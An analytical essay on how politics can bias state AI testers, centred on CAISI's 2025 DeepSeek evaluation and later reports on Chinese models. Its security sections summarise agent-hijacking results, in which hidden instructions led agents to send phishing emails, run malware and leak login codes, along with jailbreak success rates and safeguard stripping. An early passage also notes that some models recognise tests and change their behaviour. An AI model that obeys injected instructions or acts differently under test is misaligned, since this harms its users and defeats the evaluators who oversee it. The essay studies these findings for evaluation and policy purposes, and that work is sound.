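# How politics can bias state testers of AI models at home and abroad

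## How a state tester's findings can be biased

Several governments now run or fund state AI evaluators, which test AI models and report on what the models can do and what harm they could cause. The American one is a small office in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and China has state-backed testers too. Their findings reach legislators, companies choosing a model and other governments, most of whom cannot repeat the tests. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that the developers had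 not even released.

State testers answer to governments with a stake in the results, and people who doubt their findings usually suspect one of two pressures.

One bias favours domestic firms. A national champion is a firm whose commercial success its government treats as a national interest. Governments subsidise such firms, arrange mergers for them and fight off foreign buyers, as the OECD's *Roundtable on Competition Policy, Industrial Policy and National Champions* (2009) documents. The OECD volume also describes governments trying to bend merger control, ordinarily the work of a specialist office, to keep a champion out of foreign hands. In many jurisdictions a finance ministry may overrule the competition authority. Testing a model is a comparable specialist judgement, and the British institute has no statute to protect it. Ministers created it by decision, as Rost (2026) points out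 in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months.

The other pressure works against foreign firms. Threat inflation means describing a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports, as American politicians did with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, use a disinterested analyst's likely conclusion as the standard. The explanations they review differ considerably in how much blame they assign. Some scholars stress electoral and bureaucratic incentives. Others argue that leaders cannot know a rival's intentions and so prepare for the worst, or that people attribute a rival's conduct to its character and their own to circumstances. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calls the sincere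 kind "threat emphasis". Thrall and Cramer's broader definition suits test reports better, because readers can see the numbers but not the tester's motive.

Rosenberg also explains why officials tend to overstate threats. They usually suffer more for understating a threat than for overstating it, and an agency that exists to counter a threat has a reason to keep it looking serious. There are exceptions, such as Mitt Romney, who was hurt politically in the 2012 presidential campaign for calling Russia the main geopolitical threat when most Americans had al-Qaeda in mind.

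Both pressures have some basis in CAISI's own brief. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the renaming of the old safety institute and called the new centre "Pro-Innovation". CAISI is to be industry's main point of contact in government, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it must also look into "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. However, the brief also covers dangers in American systems, and Washington does not protect every domestic developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the administration put export controls on two models from Anthropic, an American company towards which it was hostile, and that CAISI's own tests had little influence on the decision. Home bias, the habit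 of judging one's own country's firms more favourably, may therefore extend to some home firms and not to others.

### Capability and safeguards

Testers measure a model's capabilities and its safeguards. Capabilities are what the model can do when someone pushes it to perform its best, including on harmful tasks. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful requests.

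To measure a model's capability, a tester wants its safeguards off, because a model that refuses to write an exploit for a software flaw may still be able to write one. Developers therefore often supply CAISI with versions that have the safeguards reduced or removed. The tester then gives the model tools, several attempts and carefully written instructions, a process called elicitation. To measure the safeguards, the tester leaves them on, sends harmful requests, perhaps disguised, and counts how often the model complies.

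Weak elicitation makes a model look less able and therefore less dangerous. Rost notes that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, and that some models now recognise a test and change their behaviour. This makes leniency harder to catch than harshness. A tester who claims that a rival's model can break into a computer network has to demonstrate the break-in, which others can then examine, while one who favours a home model can stop testing a little early and truthfully report that the tests found nothing alarming.

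The direction of a tester's bias also depends on the audience. High capability appeals to customers and investors but looks dangerous to a legislator considering regulation. A tester biased toward a home model would therefore tend to report that it leads the world in ordinary work and poses little risk. A government that restricts exports of advanced chips may want to say that a rival's model lags, which suggests the restrictions work, and also that it is dangerous, which suggests they are needed.

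A model can both lag behind the leaders and be dangerous. It can trail them by some months and still be good enough to help a criminal, or it can be mediocre at everything and refuse nothing. Finding both claims in one report is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be more suspicious if the tester had put little effort into the runs used to show that the model lags and a great deal into those used to show that it is dangerous.

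### Where the tester has discretion

A tester makes choices at four points, and can introduce bias at any of them without writing down a false number.

Bias begins with the choice of which models and risks to test. Nobody can compel a developer to hand a model to UK AISI, so the institute's coverage of closed models depends on developers' goodwill. Testers can download open-weight models without permission, so a foreign developer that publishes its weights may face a test whose terms it never discussed, while CAISI's partners work under negotiated agreements. The choice of risks matters as much. UK AISI's remit, for instance, leaves out bias and discrimination. A tester that looks for state propaganda only in foreign models will miss any in domestic ones.

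The tester must next decide how hard to push each model, whether to leave its safeguards on, and which reference model to compare it with. The reference model has a large effect on any estimate of capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's. A Chinese open-weight model will look further behind when compared with the strongest closed American model than with an American open-weight one, though neither comparison is wrong. CAISI's September 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, raised this question of which reference model to use.

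A tester has to summarize dozens of results, and most readers see only the summary. The tester decides whether to average the results, which ones go in the opening paragraph, and whether to call a model that scores five points lower "comparable" or "significantly worse".

The last choice is whether to publish. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a centre that had stopped publishing its research. A tester that works in private can still be strict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) credits CAISI and UK AISI with finding safety problems before release that developers then fixed, and developers may be more willing to share an unfinished model if its flaws will not be made public. But outsiders cannot tell whether a tester found problems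 and had them fixed or found none because it hardly looked. If a government publishes unflattering reports on foreign models and withholds those on domestic ones, the published record can be misleading even if every report in it is accurate.

### How much selection alone can do

A tester can make two equally safe models look different by choosing which results to report. Suppose that a home model and a rival's model both give harmful answers to 30 percent of harmful requests. The tester runs ten benchmarks (standard sets of requests) on each model, and chance moves each result independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester reports only the three worst results for the rival and the three best for the home model, the reported rates will average about 35 percent for the rival and 25 percent for the home model.

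The three highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. These average about 1.07. The rival's three worst results will therefore average about 5.3 points too high, and the home model's three best about 5.3 points too low. The summary will show roughly 35 percent for the rival and 25 percent for the home model, an expected gap of 10.7 points between two equally safe models.

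A reader who thought the tester had run only three benchmarks on each model would find the gap convincing. In that case, chance would give the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, and 10.7 is more than two and a half times that. Making the tester use the same three benchmarks for both models would still leave an expected gap of about 7.5 points if it picked the three on which the rival compares worst. If it instead reported each model's three worst results, both averages would come out near 35 percent, which is too high for both, but the expected gap would be zero.

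The same thing happens when developers choose which results to show. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Meta, which privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released its Llama 4 models. The paper approximates the advantage of reporting the best of N tries as √(2 ln N) standard deviations. This formula overestimates the advantage for small N (it gives 2.1 for ten tries, where the exact figure is 1.5), but the advantage does grow with every extra try.

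Even an honest official who goes through forty results looking for the "most important findings" may select them this way without noticing. The remedy is pre-commitment, which means fixing the tests, the comparisons and the rules for publication before anyone knows the results. If the tester names its three benchmarks beforehand, the expected gap between equal models falls to zero. Reporting all ten also reduces the gap due to chance, to a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Pre-commitment does not help if the tester already knows the rival's weak spots from earlier work and commits to testing those.

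### How far a wary reader discounts

Readers know roughly where a state tester's interests lie and can allow for them. The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much they can still learn. In its model, an informed sender passes a message to a reader, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender faces no direct penalty for exaggerating, and the reader cannot check the message. If the sender wants the reader to act as though a danger were somewhat greater than it is, it will exaggerate the danger. The reader expects this and discounts the message, so the sender has reason to exaggerate further. Precise statements lose their credibility, and the sender can convey only a rough range. The further the two sides' interests diverge, the wider the ranges become and the more the reader discounts the sender's reports.

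*Cheap Talk*, lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), sets out a simple version in which every level of danger is equally likely beforehand and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. If danger is measured from 0 to 100, the formula in the notes implies that a tester who wants readers to act as though the danger were 1 point higher than it is can convey at most seven distinct ranges. A tester who wants 10 points more can convey only two, "below 30" and "above 30". At 25 points or more, the tester's reports carry no information, and readers keep their earlier beliefs.

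On average, the reader in this model is not fooled, but less information gets through, which hurts both sides. A tester known for exaggerating cannot convince readers when it finds a real danger in a rival's AI model. Even a partisan tester therefore has a reason to limit its own discretion in advance. Actual readers may do worse than the reader in the model, who knows the exact size of the bias. A foreign ministry may have a fair idea of it, but someone who reads a headline probably does not.

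The result also depends on readers being unable to check the tester's message. A tester that publishes its prompts, code and transcripts gives readers evidence they can check. It cannot show a transcript of something the model did not do, but it can still leave transcripts out.

### Telling bias from a true difference

A gap between a home model and a rival's may be real, since some developers spend less on safeguards than others. Looking for a motive won't settle whether it is, because officials may be right or wrong whatever their motives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that disclosure and recusal can manage an evaluator's financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Outsiders can learn more by checking whether a tester with other incentives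 gets the same result and whether the original tester treated both sides alike.

Replication is most persuasive when the second tester would have preferred a different result. If a Chinese laboratory confirmed an American finding against a Chinese model, few people would attribute the finding to American politics. Wolitzky's notes show that a reader who hears from two informed senders can in some conditions learn the whole truth by comparing their messages, because a lie by one of them causes a disagreement. Testers from countries without a leading AI company are useful too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025 for which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. However, such institutes may depend on credits and cloud programmes from the companies whose models they test. Rost also reports that the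 United States has withdrawn from its joint testing commitments.

Access also affects which findings outsiders can replicate. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets access, and only the developer can supply a version without safeguards. Harsh findings about a rival's open-weight model are therefore easier to check than mild findings about a closed model made at home. If outsiders overturned some of the harsh findings and none of the mild ones, that would not show that the mild ones were sound.

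Giving two models the same tests, the same effort and the same rules for publication is difficult when one is closed and the other is open-weight. The closed model's developer controls the filters and monitoring between the model and its users. The open-weight model's developer cannot enforce either on every copy, and users can also remove the safety training. A tester could compare the two models as users ordinarily encounter them, or could remove the closed model's outer filters and compare what remains. Both methods are even-handed, but they can show very different gaps between the models. The comparison with filters better shows what a criminal could obtain today, while the one without them better shows how carefully each developer trained its model. If a report gives only one of the two figures, readers can't tell whether the tester chose it because it was relevant or because of the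 size of the gap.

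## The US evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models. Its R1 model made Chinese AI popular abroad. By CAISI's count, downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025. On 30 September CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the Secretary of Commerce issued a statement with it.

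### The White House's instruction

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, lists the other testing work the plan gave CAISI: biosecurity, deepfakes, critical infrastructure, malign foreign influence and the use of foreign AI systems in the United States.

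The plan handles political bias in American models through a purchasing rule, whereas Chinese models got a government test with published results. The instruction just before the one about China tells federal buyers to contract only with developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias". *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that President Trump put this into effect with an executive order the day the plan came out.

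When a government names one country in its instructions, it decides whose faults the tester looks for. CAISI was still free to find that DeepSeek's models resisted attack and told the truth about Chinese history. The brief that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI in June 2025 had included threats in American systems. By September, the list of CAISI's tasks in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered the capabilities of both American and "adversary" systems, but mentioned security vulnerabilities and malign influence only in connection with adversaries' systems. The DeepSeek evaluation used American models as the standard of comparison. CAISI measured how often they failed, but their failures could become news only if they failed more often than DeepSeek's.

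There was a good reason to ask about censorship in Chinese models in particular. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes Chinese rules that require a developer to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register its service before launching it to the public. The words "as appropriate" also allowed CAISI not to publish such results. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them.

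### What CAISI tested and found

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) and V3.1, with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of them for performance. Some are public, such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the vendors' online services. That can apply only to DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because the weights of the other models are not public.

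CAISI found that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 assessment of another Chinese model, lists the percentage of tasks that most of the same models solved on eight benchmarks.

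| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
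| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight benchmarks. On the two cyber benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80 percent more tasks than V3.1, so "over 20 percent" if anything understates the cyber gap. UK AISI later reported that open-weight models had also been well behind in its 2025 cyber tests, by more than the four or five months it measured in 2026. The gap was smaller on the other benchmarks in the US evaluation, and on MMLU-Pro it was about one point. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight and gpt-oss on six.

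CAISI also reported findings on cost, security and politics. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5-mini.

CAISI ran two kinds of security test. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. In jailbreaking, the user words a forbidden request so that it gets past the model's safety training. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious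 requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

CAISI used R1-0528 in both security comparisons because it was DeepSeek's most secure model, a choice that favoured DeepSeek. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### Secretary Lutnick's statement

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" in NIST's own release. His statement appears a few paragraphs above the findings and goes well beyond them.

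"The report is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," he said. That describes the cyber results well but the knowledge benchmarks poorly. It also treats American AI as one thing, although an American open-weight model scored below V3.1 on most of the tests in the table. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* exaggerated further, reporting that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American models across almost every benchmark, when CAISI's finding compared the best model on each side.

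Lutnick also said that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one company from one country, so its results did not show whether a French or Canadian model was safe to use. They support NIST's narrower claim that the security and censorship problems may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and national security. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a social media post in which he added: "Allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security." None of the reported findings concerns control. DeepSeek cannot control a copy that someone has downloaded, apart from whatever it trained into the model beforehand.

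NIST's release was also loosely worded. It opens by listing adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags, yet its only adoption figure is the 1,000 percent growth. Other evidence for the lag is mixed and depends on the measure. NIST's December comparison of first-month downloads implies that gpt-oss had at least about twice as many as R1. But Ticong reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, V3.1 drew about 25 percent more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight baseline did in its first month.

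### The choice of comparisons

The most hostile review, Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". Hartford develops uncensored models, as he says at the end of the essay. Some of his objections are good, and others are factually wrong.

CAISI's cost finding compares the cost of completing tasks, but he describes it as an unexplained claim about the price per token (the unit of text by which vendors charge). A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs more of them, and Ticong reports that the 35 percent figure includes retries and tool calls. iHLS, a technology news site, adds that CAISI matched the models by performance and not by size, which is the right match for a buyer who wants a job done and doesn't care how big the model is.

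The choice of reference model still matters. Under a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", CAISI gave evidence for only one such model, GPT-5-mini. If a tester tries several American models and reports the cheapest one that performs as well, the result shows whether a cheaper American option exists, but not whether American models are generally cheaper. GPT-5-mini is also closed, so a company that wants to run a model on its own machines can't use it. For that company, the relevant comparison would be V3.1 against gpt-oss.

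Hartford also complains that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. Testers have a sound reason to keep some questions private, since a developer can train on published ones, deliberately or by accident, and raise its model's score without improving the model. The objection matters little for performance, because Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA are public, anyone with the computing power can run DeepSeek's weights on them, and GPT-5 scores higher than DeepSeek on them. It would matter a great deal for a private set of political questions, because the tester must use judgement in wording the questions and deciding which answers count as wrong. An agency could meet the objection by sharing such a set in confidence with a laboratory in another country.

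His remaining complaint is that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. He overlooks gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI did include. Elsewhere in the essay he calls it very easy to jailbreak, but gives no figures. Still, he is right to ask about open models, because DeepSeek's models are both Chinese and open-weight, unlike GPT-5 and Opus 4, and either difference could explain a weakness in safeguards. The 8 percent figure in NIST's release covers the American reference models together. To separate the two explanations, one would want the figure for gpt-oss alone and figures for several other open models from various countries.

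Hartford also accuses NIST of conflating three ways of using DeepSeek: through the company's own app, which sends data to China; through another company's servers; and on a user's own computer, when no data leaves the machine. He invites readers to run the weights locally and watch for network traffic. They would see none, and NIST does not claim to have found spying or hidden code. But his test cannot show whether an agent is vulnerable to hijacking. An agent that reads an email containing malicious instructions can send out its user's passwords whether the model runs in Hangzhou or on a laptop, because the agent has network access even if the model does not.

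The meaning of the 94 percent jailbreaking figure depends on where the model runs. A criminal with some skill gains little from R1-0528's weak resistance to jailbreaks, because he could also strip the safeguards from a stronger open model, as NIST (2026) acknowledged in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. A company that offers the model to customers has more reason to worry about the figure.

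### The party-narrative test

The test that the Action Plan had asked for used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. In December 2025, NIST explained how a later, larger version is scored. Each question comes with a set of party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of those points that the model's answer agrees with.

The rates of propaganda behind the headline figure of "four times as many" were low. Ticong reports that V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points 5 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. V3.1's rate was roughly double the American one in English and four to six times as high in Chinese. An American office using the model in English would encounter the problem much less often than the headline figure suggests.

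Someone had to write the talking points and decide which were inaccurate. An answer claiming that the army killed nobody in Beijing in June 1989 is plainly false. But the claim that Taiwan is part of China is a political position that one government holds and others dispute or avoid, so marking it "inaccurate" takes a side. The more such positions the list contains, the more the score measures distance from American foreign policy. The percentages in NIST's release and in Ticong's account do not separate false claims from political positions, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from falsehoods. Publishing the talking points, with the reason for marking each one, would let Chinese and other critics challenge particular items.

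But people outside government found the same tendency. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), published three months before CAISI's report, cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most tightly controlled model up to then. On sensitive questions about China, it kept repeating state media's stock phrases. NIST wrote in December that R1-0528 was also the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, though CAISI used different questions. CEIAS also cites earlier studies that found censorship, propaganda and favouritism towards Chinese leaders in Chinese models. The direction of the finding therefore seems secure, but the factor of four depends on CAISI's list.

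CAISI gave American models scores of 2 to 3 percent for repeating Chinese narratives but, as Hartford points out, did not test whether they repeated American ones. The White House itself thought American models biased enough to need a purchasing rule, even though American law does not oblige developers to follow a party line. A test would be a better way than a rule to find out whether the models are biased, and one that treats both sides alike is not hard to design. *Hawkish AI?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the same foreign-policy questions, on matters such as escalation and alliances, to American, French and Chinese models. It found DeepSeek-V3 prone to hawkish recommendations, and its method would have exposed the same fault in an American model.

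### Outside tests of the security findings

The jailbreaking result has the best independent support. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 succeeded, compared with 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview. Cisco sells security products and may profit from alarming results, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor one country's models. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University built a version of R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. This suggests that these Chinese developers also thought the original was not safe enough.

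The finding did not hold for all of DeepSeek's later models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week as CAISI's report, too late for CAISI to test it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), an academic benchmark, found that jailbreaks succeeded 9.6 percent of the time against V3.2 and 45.3 percent of the time against V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the same model. These rates come from different attacks, so they cannot be compared with CAISI's 94 percent. But they show how much safeguards can vary among one developer's models, which is a reason to apply CAISI's result to the models it tested and not to DeepSeek as a company, still less to Chinese AI.

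The evidence on hijacking is less settled. In academic tests of later models, whether a gap appears depends on the attack. *LITMUS* (2026) tested attacks on agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Indirect attacks succeeded consistently against both. When the attacker openly claimed to be running a security exercise or a debugging session, DeepSeek's model seemed to take this as a sign of legitimate work and complied somewhat more often, while Claude reacted very differently. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks through the resources that an agent uses, keeping the agent software, tools and settings constant. The attacks succeeded 89.6 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1 percent against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

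Neither result refutes CAISI's, since the models are newer and the attacks different, but both show how much a ratio like "12 times" depends on the attacks used. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, one model can be 12 times as likely as another to obey an attacker only if the other obeys less than about 8 percent of the time. The American models were below that level in CAISI's tests, where Ticong reports that they tried to send out two-factor login codes 4 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for R1. With attacks strong enough to beat GPT-5.5 nine times in ten, no model could look even 20 percent worse. A tester could therefore get a large ratio by using attacks that the home models had already learned to resist, or a small one by using attacks that beat every model. CAISI's result would be easier to interpret if it had published success rates for attacks of several strengths,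 chosen before the tests began.

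## US evaluations of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Between December 2025 and July 2026, CAISI reported on four newer Chinese models and changed its method considerably. Unlike the 2025 release on DeepSeek, none of the four reports includes a statement by the Secretary of Commerce.

The first covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. NIST still listed scores on eight benchmarks and gave no overall score and no lag in months. The scores were hard to sum up because Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark and Opus 4 on three benchmarks in science and mathematics, but trailed both on software and cyber tasks. NIST called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. Its table shows gains of about 7 points on both mathematics benchmarks, 14 points on one cyber benchmark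 and none on the other cyber benchmark, so calling the improvement modest was a judgment by whoever wrote the summary.

NIST also reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. The three later reports contain no censorship test, although the White House had asked for such tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

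DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On 1 May CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models then publicly available. CAISI had run nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were not public: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

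| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
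| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall ability | All | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The last row comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. Model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

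p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because the estimates account for each benchmark's difficulty, CAISI can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. On a task that V4 solves 20 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78 percent of the time. V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 51 points, so it should succeed about 57 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.4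 mini solves half the time. The two scores have margins of error of 28 and 46 points, so that lead could be due to chance.

CAISI expressed the gap in months by finding an American model of similar ability and counting back to its release. It chose GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If GPT-5 and V4 are equally capable, the frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, V4's margin of error equals only about two weeks.

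The choice of benchmarks matters much more. A single ability score assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task, and these results don't fit that assumption well. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, trailed it by no more than 5 points on two, and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI gives each field equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. Under that rule, applied to these nine alone, those last three benchmarks carry half the weight. If V4 had matched Opus 4.6 overall, its lag would have been under three months.

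Weighting each field equally is one of several sensible rules. CAISI states that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not select benchmarks by their results. But the statement appears in a chart caption, with no date or reference to an earlier public plan, so readers have to take CAISI's word for it. The chart itself shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen beside some of CAISI's "on which DeepSeek V4 lags". However, CAISI's main table includes all nine results.

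CAISI dropped abstract reasoning from its next report, two months later, without giving a reason. V4 had done badly on the abstract puzzles, so the change would probably make Chinese models look closer to the frontier, which one would not expect from a tester trying to make the gap look wider.

CAISI also tried to avoid handicapping V4 by accident, since an open-weight model can perform badly if the tester installs it wrongly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, to confirm that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result. It also controlled the agent software and token budgets to keep the models comparable. The GPQA check is a good test of the setup for question answering, but it is less informative about agent work, where V4 was weakest, because an agent's score also depends on the software around the model and how well the two work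 together.

CAISI set its estimate against DeepSeek's own figures, on which V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models only about two months old. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, not two, in a passage that Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted on his weblog. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also cites this admission and calls it broadly consistent with a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed by two to five months, not the six that CAISI's comparison implied.

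### Which American model to compare on cost

CAISI's cost comparison favoured the Chinese model. It found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results across the seven ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In 2025 CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1.

GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model in the comparison because CAISI had excluded any that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Publishing this rule is an improvement, since anyone can now challenge it.

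The price filter could bias the result in either direction. It uses the price of tokens rather than the cost of the finished job, so it could exclude a good American option. But it also removes the expensive American models that would make V4 look like the best bargain. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) includes such a model, comparing V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar ability on short cyber tasks. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, so Opus cost about 45 times as much. CAISI's figure is the one a buyer needs to find the cheapest adequate American model, while a buyer deciding whether to stop paying for Opus needs UK AISI's.

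Both institutes counted only tasks both models solved, so neither figure includes money spent on tasks that either model failed. CAISI's comparison also left out its two non-public benchmarks. It excluded PortBench because the method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because the GPT-5.4 mini run had technical problems. GPT-5.4 mini is a closed model, as GPT-5-mini was in the 2025 comparison.

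### GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is the fullest of the four reports. It came out even though, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

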